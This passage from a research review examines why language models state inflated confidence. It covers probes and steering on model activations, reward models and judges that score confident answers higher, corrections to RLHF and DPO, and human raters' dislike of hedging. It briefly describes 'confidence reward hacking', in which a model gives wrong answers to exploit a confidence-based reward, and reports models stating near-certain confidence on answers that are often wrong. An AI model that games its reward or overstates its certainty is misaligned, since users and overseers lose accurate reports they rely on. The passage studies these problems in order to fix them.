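Qwen's best result, at strength 0.5, is more encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.130, compared with the 0.141 it would have scored by writing 17%, the share of its answers that were right, every time. Its stated confidence therefore still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, although its ECE was higher than Llama's. At strength 0.8, Qwen's ECE and Brier score were both 0.170, which is the result of writing 0 every time when 17% of the answers are right.

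Correcting the numbers after the model has written them can reduce ECE just as well. Platt scaling, which uses answers known to be right or wrong to fit a simple curve from stated confidence to accuracy, reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.568 to 0.008. Steering is more useful as evidence about the cause, because it shows that changing ten components can greatly lower the stated confidence. The researchers repeated the search and the steering with Qwen2.5-7B and reduced its ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

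The gains were smaller on MMLU, where the models were less overconfident before steering. Steering reduced Llama's ECE there from 0.171 to 0.074, but its Brier score improved only from 0.265 to 0.242, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether the information a network has about its accuracy also determines the confidence it states. They worked mostly with base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They fitted one probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state if asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

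In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the two directions were almost at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle, was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains a good estimate of its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

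The right angle is weaker evidence for this than it seems. An activation contains thousands of numbers, and in a space with so many dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. When Miao and Ungar compared groups of ten directions for accuracy with groups of ten for confidence, the average angle was between 76.0 and 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1 degrees for random groups. So the directions for accuracy and confidence are about as far apart as unrelated directions.

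Two quantities can be related even when the directions that represent them are at right angles. On a graph of people's heights and weights, the axes are at right angles, but taller people still tend to weigh more. Miao and Ungar found that the strongest correlation between the two groups of directions was 0.40, so the network's information about accuracy was modestly related to its stated confidence.

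Finding the directions by subtracting average activations gave different angles. The cosine similarity rose to 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating. It fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions were partly opposed, when the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so the difference must come from the instructions rather than from reasoning.

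Miao and Ungar's steering experiments are stronger evidence that the confidence direction affects the output. On TriviaQA, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 48%. Steering lowered this average to 18% or raised it to 88%. They then used the accuracy probe to choose a different steering strength for each question. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced Mistral's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.351 to 0.033. The model's activations thus contained an estimate that the researchers could read with a probe and use to improve the stated confidence.

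### Having a signal and reporting it

The three studies are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether stated confidence is a real self-assessment. A model can have useful information about its accuracy and still report it poorly. Gemma can store an assessment of its answer and use it in the rating, while other components raise the number for any answer the model has committed to. The network may also contain information about its accuracy that has little influence on the number.

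When a model reports its confidence poorly, the probabilities it states may be too high, and they may also be in the wrong order. A correction such as Platt scaling can fix the first problem but not the second.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, where they tested two reasoning models on factual questions. They fitted a probe to the activation just before the final answer, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions, then applied it to other tests. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions (questions about named entities) and NQ-open (another version of the Google questions).

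| Test | Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | Stated | 0.529 | 0.812 | 0.455 |
| EntityQuestions | Probe | 0.014 | 0.913 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open | Stated | 0.436 | 0.705 | 0.416 |
| NQ-open | Probe | 0.078 | 0.826 | 0.177 |

Here the probe's low ECE came with good discrimination. Qwen got 26.7% of the entity questions right, and stating that percentage every time would have given a Brier score of 0.196, twice the probe's. The ECE comparison favors the probe because the researchers fitted it to answers already marked right or wrong. That advantage doesn't explain the whole difference in AUROC, since rescaling the stated numbers wouldn't have changed their order. The stated confidence had lost part of the signal, but its AUROC of 0.812 means that much of the signal still reached the output and that the numbers were mainly too high.

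The probe is better at recognizing which questions a model can answer than at choosing between its answers. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same TriviaQA question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen. In one case, the question was which British city became the country's first European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York instead of Glasgow and stated a confidence of 85. The probe gave York 66%, which was lower but still high for a wrong answer.

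The researchers also replaced the stated numbers in Qwen's own answers with the probe's estimates and trained the base version of the model on the result. On questions from other tests, the new model's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original. Training can therefore teach a model to report the signal better.

The amount of the signal that reaches the output seems to vary widely. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence correlated at only 0.086 with confidence measured from the models' behavior and activations, while those two measures agreed moderately with each other. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could detect that a calculation used corrupted input, but stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final output looked plausible.

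Knowledge that seems hidden inside a model can sometimes be recovered from its output logits, without a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "YES" every time, although only half did. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the logits for "YES" and "NO" already had an AUROC of 0.89. This difference was generally larger for valid conclusions but never fell below zero, so the answer was always "YES". Subtracting one constant from it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

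The constant is like the overall level of stated confidence, which can be far too high even when the order of the confidences is mostly right. Preference training didn't originally cause the bias here, because the base model had a similar bias towards "YES". The test used yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show where a bias towards high percentages comes from.

### Before and after post-training

The main experiments tested open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on questions with short factual answers. Much larger models, or models that write long explanations, could compute their confidence differently. Neither Kumaran and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compared the same network before and after preference training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that post-training may have strengthened the components they found, but leave the comparison to later work.

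Miao and Ungar provide some evidence that part of the mechanism exists before post-training and survives it. They took steering directions for stated confidence from base models and applied them to the chat versions. Llama's chat version stated an average confidence of 88% without steering, and the base model's direction could lower this to 11% or raise it to 96%.

Post-training may still have raised the confidence Llama states. Without steering, the base version's stated confidence averaged between 45% and 52% across four sets of questions, far below the chat version's 88%. But in another of the paper's experiments, the base version averaged only 19% to 24% without steering, so its stated confidence depends heavily on the setup. The chat version had also been through more than preference training, so any increase may not be due to preference training alone.

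Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed a version of Llama 3.1 8B through imitation, preference training with DPO, and right-or-wrong rewards. They measured the token probabilities of its answers rather than asking it for a percentage. They report that imitation concentrated the probability on fewer tokens, and that preference training then widened the gap between the most probable token and the alternatives. Across five pairs of base and chat models, wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training.

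In Mistral-7B, the gap between the leading token and the other candidates grew mainly in the last 15% of the layers. Some of the components that raise Qwen's stated confidence are also in that part of the network. But in Huang and colleagues' experiment, confident right answers formed just as late, so the location isn't specific to overconfidence.

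## Reward models shown the same answer with high and low confidence

In RLHF, a language model learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. To test whether this training rewards high stated confidence, researchers can give a reward model the same answer twice, once with high confidence and once with low, and compare the scores. Leng and colleagues did this with 15 open reward models, then ran RLHF and measured stated confidence afterwards.

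The first experiment compared two pairs of public models. Each pair had a model trained by imitation and a version of it that had also gone through preference training, with PPO for Llama 3 8B and DPO for Tulu 2 7B. The models answered questions from CommonsenseQA and five other tests and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. In both pairs, the imitation-trained model used more of the scale, while the preference-trained one mostly gave ratings near the top. This comparison isolates the effect of preference training much better than comparing base and chat versions would. The results were published as plots of the ratings, which show the direction of the change more clearly than its size.

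### One answer, two numbers

The researchers tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of almost 3,000 prompts that each come with a good answer and a worse one. They added an instruction to give a response and then rate one's confidence in its "accuracy or helpfulness" from 0 to 10. They then attached a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each answer, using random whole numbers from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

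The table shows how often each answer won in the four conditions, first for ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and then for the DPO version of Tulu 2. A DPO model can serve as a reward model because its training gives every answer an implicit score.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer against bad answer, no numbers | Good wins 2,737 to 231 | Good wins 2,240 to 745 |
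| Same good answer, high against low confidence | High wins 2,884 to 89 | High wins 1,780 to 1,205 |
| Same bad answer, high against low confidence | High wins 2,598 to 374 | High wins 1,755 to 1,222 |
| Good answer with low confidence against bad answer with high confidence | Bad wins 1,754 to 1,198 | Good wins 1,922 to 1,063 |

The results for bad answers reveal a bias, since confidence in a good answer is justified. ArmoRM scored the confident version of a bad answer higher 87% of the time, only ten percentage points less often than for good answers. When neither answer stated a numerical confidence, it scored the bad answer above the good one in 8% of comparisons. This rose to 59% when the bad answer came with high confidence and the good one with low confidence.

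Tulu's bias was weaker, but it scored the high-confidence version higher about 60% of the time, whether the answer was good or bad. All 15 models were biased toward high confidence to some degree.

### Why such a reward leads to extreme numbers

A toy model shows what a language model would learn from this kind of reward. Suppose that stating a confidence s, between 0 and 1, earns a bonus of s. If the answer is wrong and the rater notices, the model loses 4s, so a confident error costs more than a hesitant one. The rater notices half of the errors. For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward is

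s − (1 − p) × 0.5 × 4s = s(2p − 1).

The average reward is the stated confidence, s, multiplied by a quantity that depends only on p, the chance that the answer is right. If p is above 0.5, the average reward is highest at s = 1, and if p is below 0.5, it is highest at s = 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.12 when the model states 60% and 0.20 when it states 100%.

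Even with a more careful rater, the best number to state is still 0% or 100%. If the rater notices every error, the average reward is s(4p − 3), and the best number switches from 0% to 100% at p = 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the rater notices only one error in five, the average reward is s(0.2 + 0.8p), which is positive for every p, so the model should always state 100%. Changing the size of the penalty also only moves the switching point. A linear reward is always highest at one end of the range, unless it is flat. The true probability is the best number to state only if the reward curves, as the Brier score does. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward of this kind.

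In the RewardBench test, real reward models usually scored answers with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 above the same answers with a stated confidence of 0 to 3. This doesn't show that their scores rise linearly with confidence, but any reward that rises with stated confidence whether or not the answer is right will train a model to state higher numbers.

In practice, training doesn't go all the way to the extreme, because developers also penalize the language model for drifting away from its starting version. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best compromise:

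new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R / β),

where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model scores an answer 0.05 higher with "10" than with "8". At a β of 0.05, the odds of writing 10 rather than 8 would rise by a factor of about 2.7. At a β of 0.01, they would rise by a factor of almost 150. A small bias in the reward model can therefore have a large effect if training runs long enough with a weak penalty.

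### What the training runs produced

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, starting from versions that had had imitation training but no preference training. In the ordinary PPO run, none of the 20,480 prompts included their request for a confidence score. In a second run, they added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, which now scored answers that included a number. Two further runs used corrections called PPO-M and PPO-C.

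The table averages the 12 published results for each model, which come from six sets of questions answered with and without written reasoning. The last column is the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which is an upper limit on the model's average stated confidence. The true average is close to this limit if nearly all the calibration error comes from overconfidence.

| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
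|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation only | 54.9% | 0.387 | 0.56 | 94% |
| Llama, ordinary PPO | 59.2% | 0.355 | 0.56 | 95% |
| Llama, PPO with confidence requests | 58.8% | 0.403 | 0.52 | 99% |
| Llama, PPO-M | 60.2% | 0.315 | 0.56 | 92% |
| Llama, PPO-C | 59.7% | 0.271 | 0.56 | 87% |
| Mistral, imitation only | 58.5% | 0.369 | 0.56 | 95% |
| Mistral, ordinary PPO | 59.5% | 0.369 | 0.55 | 96% |
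| Mistral, PPO with confidence requests | 59.6% | 0.373 | 0.54 | 97% |
| Mistral, PPO-M | 59.6% | 0.299 | 0.56 | 90% |
| Mistral, PPO-C | 59.7% | 0.324 | 0.57 | 92% |

In the paper's results, ordinary PPO did not consistently make calibration worse than in the starting models, although the text says it did. ECE rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons, and average ECE fell for Llama and stayed the same for Mistral. This is partly because accuracy improved. Stated confidence probably rose by about one point.

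The imitation-trained models seem to have stated about 94% or 95% confidence on average while getting fewer than 60% of the questions right, so most of the overconfidence in these two models was there before preference training. The average ECE is this high partly because the models got only about a tenth of the GSM8K problems right without written reasoning.

Preference training harmed Llama's calibration more when the reward model could score the confidence numbers directly. With confidence requests in the training prompts, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K without reasoning was 10.46% and its ECE was 0.8954. These add up to exactly 1, and the AUROC was exactly 0.5, which is what a model would get by writing 10 after every answer. The results on the object-counting test follow the same pattern, with and without reasoning. A reward that rises with confidence would be expected to produce this outcome.

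Mistral changed much less. Its training used a drift penalty five times as strong, a learning rate one fifth as high, and a different reward model, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

The run with confidence requests and the PPO-M run used the same prompts and starting model and differed only in the reward model, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the reward model's effect. Replacing the ordinary reward model with the corrected one lowered Llama's ECE from 0.403 to 0.315 and Mistral's from 0.373 to 0.299.

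### Correcting the reward model

PPO-M retrains the reward model before PPO begins. The researchers took pairs of good and bad answers from 12 public datasets, keeping pairs with a clear difference in quality where the dataset had scores. They gave each answer both a random high confidence and a random low one. Leng and colleagues then trained the reward model with this loss:

loss = −log σ(R(good, high) − R(good, low)) − log σ(R(bad, low) − R(bad, high)).

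The first term is small when a good answer scores higher with high confidence than with low confidence, and the second is small when a bad answer scores higher with low confidence than with high confidence. No new labels are needed, because the datasets already include labels for which answer is better.

On RewardBench, Llama's original reward model scored the high-confidence version higher for 97% of the good answers and 94% of the bad ones. After retraining, the figures were 64% and 38%, so the model usually favored high confidence for good answers and low confidence for bad ones, though by a modest margin. It remained about as good as before at choosing between good and bad answers without confidence scores.

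But this loss, like ordinary preference data, doesn't train a reward model to favor the true probability. If the model can't tell the answers in a group apart and 60% of them are good, it learns to score high confidence above low confidence for all of them, by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If only 40% are good, it learns to score low confidence higher by the same amount. Because the high numbers are random, the loss also doesn't favor 7 over 10 when 7 is closer to the truth.

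On TruthfulQA, the ordinary PPO model gave especially high probability to a confidence score of 10, and the PPO-M model to a score of 9.

### Correcting the reward

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation of the reward. When a prompt asks for a confidence score, the method first removes the number from the answer and gets the reward model's score for the rest, written r̂. It compares this score with Δ, a running average of recent scores, which moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's average. The confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is s. The final reward is

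r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5).

Let Δ be 1, and consider a good answer with a score of 3 and a bad one with a score of −1.

| Stated confidence | Reward for the good answer | Reward for the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 10 | 5 | −3 |

High confidence earns more on the good answer and less on the bad one, which is the right direction. The formula can also be written as

r = Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ),

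so the stated confidence works like the size of a bet that the answer will score above average. A model that states 0 makes no bet and receives Δ whatever it has written.

This reward is linear in s, so it has the same weakness as the toy model. If the answer has a 60% chance of being the good one and a 40% chance of being the bad one, the average of r̂ is 1.4 and the average reward is 1 + 0.8s. Stating 6 out of 10 earns 1.48, and stating 10 earns 1.80. If the chances are reversed, the average reward is 1 − 0.8s, and the best number is 0. A model that maximized this reward would therefore state only 0 or 10. When it states 0, every answer earns the same reward, so nothing encourages it to write a good one. This is close to what *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls "confidence reward hacking", in which a model gives wrong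 answers because it can state a fitting confidence for them.

Comparing r̂ with Δ is also a problem because r̂ measures the reward model's preference rather than correctness. If answers to a whole class of questions tend to get low scores, PPO-C will push confidence down even when those answers are correct.

The corrections still lowered the ECE in most tests. Brief training and the drift penalty kept the models away from the extremes, and because stated confidence started at about 95%, any reduction helped. AUROC stayed close to 0.56 under both methods, so the improvement came from lower stated confidence rather than from better separation of right and wrong answers.

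The 2 in the PPO-C formula sets the strength of the correction. When the researchers raised this coefficient from 0.5 to 2, Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA without reasoning fell from 0.155 to 0.046, but its score on Arena-Hard, a test with 500 technical requests, also fell slightly, from 14.7 to 13.7. Ordinary PPO scored 14.6 on Arena-Hard.

### The same correction for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, so Leng and colleagues added PPO-M's two comparisons directly to the DPO loss. They applied this method, called CDPO, to public versions of Mistral and Llama that had already been through DPO. The average ECE over the six tests, with and without reasoning, fell from 0.362 to 0.224 for Mistral and from 0.423 to 0.293 for Llama. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.63 for Mistral and from 0.55 to 0.60 for Llama, so CDPO also taught these models to give right answers higher confidence than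 wrong ones more often, which the PPO corrections didn't do.

A control run makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers continued ordinary DPO on the same pairs of good and bad answers, without the confidence comparisons. This alone reduced Mistral's ECE to 0.283, more than half of the full improvement, but left Llama's almost unchanged at 0.418. So ordinary preference training can raise or lower stated confidence, depending on the data.

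The DPO models that the researchers started from also had a lower average ECE than their imitation-trained versions, 0.362 compared with 0.369 for Mistral and 0.423 compared with 0.488 for Llama. As with PPO, ECE fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Confidence, estimated as the sum of accuracy and ECE, rose by about one percentage point for Mistral and two for Llama.

### Could the test be misleading?

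Preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores, so a line such as "Confidence: 2" is unfamiliar input for most reward models. Their reaction to it might be accidental and have little relevance to normal training. Leng and colleagues partly tested this by removing the instruction that asks for a confidence score and leaving only the score at the end of the answer. The table shows how often the high-confidence answer scored higher for six of the 15 models.

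| Model | Good answers, with request | Bad answers, with request | Good answers, no request | Bad answers, no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 97% | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% | 61% | 53% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 82% | 65% | 59% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 74% | 67% | 41% | 39% |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 60% | 59% | 62% | 62% |
| UltraRM-13B | 56% | 55% | 52% | 48% |

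Without the request, ArmoRM's preference on bad answers almost disappeared and StableLM's reversed. The paper calls the bias in this setting similar but more subtle, which is true of most of the models but not of StableLM. The model in the first row, which supplied the rewards for Llama's ordinary PPO run, had a strong bias with or without the request.

The result matters even if the numbers are unfamiliar to the reward model, because the language model learns from whatever score it gets. Llama's run with confidence requests shows that a reward model's scores for unfamiliar numbers can push a model's stated confidence to the top of the scale. But if no training prompt asks for a number and the model doesn't give one unprompted, the reward model has none to score. Any change in stated confidence must then come indirectly, for instance from a preference for confident wording that carries over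 to numbers. This was the case in the ordinary PPO runs, where confidence rose only slightly.

A low confidence score may also suggest a poor answer rather than uncertainty about whether it is correct. The requested score covers accuracy or helpfulness, and many RewardBench prompts, such as one about how to detail a car, have no single correct answer. Car-detailing instructions that end with "Confidence: 2" read as if their writer thinks they are poor, so marking them down is reasonable even if they are fine. The "bad" answers are only worse than the alternatives and needn't contain any false statement, so the 87% for ArmoRM is not a rate of rewarding confident errors.

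The test also compares confidence scores of 7–10 with scores of 0–3, which is too coarse to show whether reward models prefer 95% to 80%. That choice matters more in practice because chat models rarely state low numbers. The named models in the test are open and fairly small, with 1.4 to 20 billion parameters, and companies may train their own reward models on data that includes requests for confidence.

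### Newer reward models and AI judges

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of which were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. Its main test compared "The answer is X" with the hedged "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", using questions from MMLU, GSM8K and two other datasets.

Adding the hedge to the correct answer made the reward models choose it over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then first in the ranking, a hedged correct answer on MMLU beat a direct wrong answer only 46% of the time. When both answers were wrong, this model preferred the hedged one in 2% of comparisons, although hedging a wrong answer is more honest than asserting it. The one clear exception was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which preferred hedged wrong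 answers 63% of the time on one of the four question sets.

The penalty also depended little on whether the reward models ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU questions where the Skywork model did, it scored the direct version of the correct answer higher 99.7% of the time. It still did so 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong, where doubt would have been appropriate.

Fein and colleagues labeled answers with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and recorded which label earned the highest reward. They then correlated that label with whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. An ideal reward model would favor "high" when it could and "low" when it couldn't. The correlation was 0.35 for the Skywork model based on Llama, 0.27 for the Allen Institute's model, 0.18 and 0.07 for two Skywork models based on Qwen, and zero for an older model.

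Reward models from the same developer thus differ a good deal, and the best ones connect confidence with correctness to some extent. But Fein and colleagues don't report how often "high" won overall, so their test doesn't directly replicate Leng and colleagues' main finding.

They also tried a fix that needs no retraining. They found the direction in the reward model's activations that corresponds to each confidence label and subtracted it before the model computed its score. Subtracting it at full strength raised the correlation for the larger Qwen-based model from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for the Llama-based Skywork model from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because the direction also carried useful information about correctness in that model. Removing the hedging direction worked better and cut the average penalty for hedges to about zero. Developers of reward models still treat hedging as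 an open problem. *BiasReducer* (2026), a correction method from September, includes it among the biases it considers.

Language models that act as judges have a similar tendency. Developers use them in place of human raters, so their biases can enter the preference data. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added expressions of certainty and uncertainty to answers without changing their correctness. Most of the judges gave lower scores to answers with either kind of expression, and the penalty was larger for uncertainty. This test also used phrases rather than percentages.

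None of these experiments compares an exact number with a rounded one, such as 87.35% with 87%. The closest evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, who chose the labels "low", "medium" and "high" because some reward models were biased towards specific numbers on a rating scale, though they don't say which ones. If reward models give particular numbers higher scores regardless of the answer, training could reinforce a language model's tendency to repeat a few of those numbers, but this bias isn't evidence that reward models score decimals higher.

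### A training run in which confidence did not rise

Lamparth and colleagues found that training the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B with the leading Skywork reward model changed neither Llama's stated confidence nor its accuracy on TriviaQA and MMLU. They trained it with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and repeated the run with four random seeds.

Confidence rose only when they added a penalty for long answers:

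reward = R − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 4 or 8. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also stated higher confidence and got fewer TriviaQA questions right, while its accuracy on MMLU held steady. Lamparth and colleagues explain this as "reward bias substitution": when a penalty blocks one way of pleasing the reward model, training exploits another that goes along with it.

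The model's confidence rose under the length penalty, so it can't have stayed level in the ordinary run because it was already at its maximum. The result shows that further training against a current reward model doesn't necessarily raise stated confidence. But because Meta had already post-trained this model before the experiment, the result can't show what the first round of preference training did.

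## What human raters reward: confidence, hedging and exact numbers

Reward models learn from choices between answers, many of them made by human raters. If those raters prefer confident wording, a reward model that scores hedged answers lower correctly predicts their preferences, and a more accurate model would have the same bias.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this preference in four public datasets used to train an open reward model from OpenAssistant. They counted hedges, such as "I think it's", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", in the answers raters chose and the answers they rejected.

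| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and expressions of certainty were both more common in rejected answers, by small but statistically significant margins. Since every comparison has one chosen and one rejected answer, the counts imply that raters chose about 47% of the answers with a hedge and 48% of those with an expression of certainty. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than answers with an expression of certainty. They chose hedged answers 8% less often than answers with an expression of certainty and 9% less often than plain ones.

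Some of the raters' dislike of hedging may be a preference for correct answers. When Zhou and colleagues had nine chat models answer MMLU questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. If hedged answers in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters who cared only about correctness would have rejected more of them. The counts don't control for this. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, as its name indicates, so some of the preferences may not come from people.

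### From a small preference to a large penalty

The OpenAssistant reward model penalized hedges much more heavily than would be expected from the counts. Zhou and colleagues used it to score 30 common ways of beginning an answer to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. Under the standard reward-model loss, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a predicted probability of more than 99% that a rater would prefer the plain version.

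The two results are not directly comparable because a hedge in the datasets is usually one phrase in a longer text, whereas the opening was the whole answer in this test, with no city after "I think it's". The scores are therefore weak evidence about hedges before correct answers, which Fein and colleagues tested more directly with newer reward models.

The counts may still matter because training can amplify a small difference in reward. Suppose a reward model learned only from these counts. A hedged answer, which wins 47% of its comparisons, would score about 0.12 below its rivals. With a drift penalty β of 0.05, the odds of writing the hedge would fall by a factor of about 10. For expressions of certainty, the score difference would be 0.08 and the odds would fall by a factor of about 5. Both would become rarer, but hedges would decline faster, so a model that had to comment on its certainty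 would choose an expression of certainty more often than before, even though no rater had rewarded one.

### Which model versions declare certainty

Zhou and colleagues compared a base model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family (davinci) with a version trained by imitation (text-davinci-002) and a version trained with RLHF (text-davinci-003). Most of their prompts asked for an expression of certainty or uncertainty along with the answer. The first two models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF version did the reverse. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, except in the smallest chat model, which still hedged more often than it expressed certainty.

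The GPT-3 comparison is more useful for studying preference training, because the imitation-trained version already favored hedges. But OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between the two releases. The chat models rarely mentioned how certain they were unless asked to.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, provide a cleaner comparison of stages in the public versions of Tulu 3 8B. They asked whether a model's wording matched its own uncertainty. A second language model rated how decisively each claim was worded, from 0 to 1. The researchers took the model's confidence in a claim from the share of 20 further answers that agreed with it. The score for an answer is

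faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where the average runs over the claims in the answer. For a whole test, they weighted all levels of confidence equally. A model that always sounds completely sure therefore scores about 0.5, because its confidence is then 0.5 on average and its decisiveness is always 1.

| Tulu 3 8B | Faithfulness, plain question | Faithfulness, best prompt | Correlation of decisiveness and confidence |
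|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| After DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| After right-or-wrong rewards | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

The "best prompt" is whichever prompt scored highest on each test. Preference training left the faithfulness score almost unchanged, but it removed the correlation between how sure the model sounded and how consistent its answers were. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B also had a much higher correlation (0.65) than its chat version (−0.09), while for Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was low in both versions.

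The correlation compares averages for whole tests, so it shows whether a model hedges more on tests where its answers vary more, but not whether it does so on individual questions. The correlation could also fall without any change in wording. If DPO makes a model repeat its best answer, as in the Mistral comparison, confidence measured by agreement will be high on almost every test, leaving little variation to correlate with the wording.

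### Errors in assertive answers

Raters who want only correct answers may still reward confident ones if confidence makes errors harder to see. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this with paid raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under instructions that the raters did not see. One instruction asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer, and another for a cautious, defensive and uncertain one. One group of raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

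The raters missed factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in answers written under the cautious instruction than in answers written with no instruction, but the researchers found fewer. The researchers suggest that the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

In the toy model where reward rises with stated confidence, the rater notices the same share of errors however confident the answer sounds. If assertive wording makes raters notice fewer errors, confident errors reduce the language model's average reward even less.

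Another experiment suggests how the mistake arises. The researchers showed raters some answers that belonged to a different question, which made them irrelevant but no less accurate. The raters still marked more factual errors in them, so their general impression of an answer seems to affect how they judge its facts. Factual errors also lowered the overall quality scores much less than refusals did.

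Perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, which is much stronger than anything in the preference counts. But the cautious instruction changed more than the hedging, because it told the model to respond as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin. That answer is worse regardless of its hedging, so a low rating for it wouldn't show that raters dislike hedges. The instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The comparison of error rates left out refusals, but the correlation may include them.

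Hosking and colleagues also compared Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. At the same rated quality, Llama sounded more assertive. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The models also differ in size, developer and training data, so something other than RLHF could explain the result.

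### Different raters, different preferences

HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons that Anthropic published, was one of the datasets in the counts. It also appears in a broader analysis of seven preference datasets by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They didn't decide in advance which features to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two answers down into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how each feature affected the outcome with

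Pr(first answer wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, β and γ are fitted to the raters' choices. Here β is a weight for the feature, not the drift penalty. The table shows the features closest to confidence and hedging.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
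| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice without a clarifying question | +7 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer without qualifications | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

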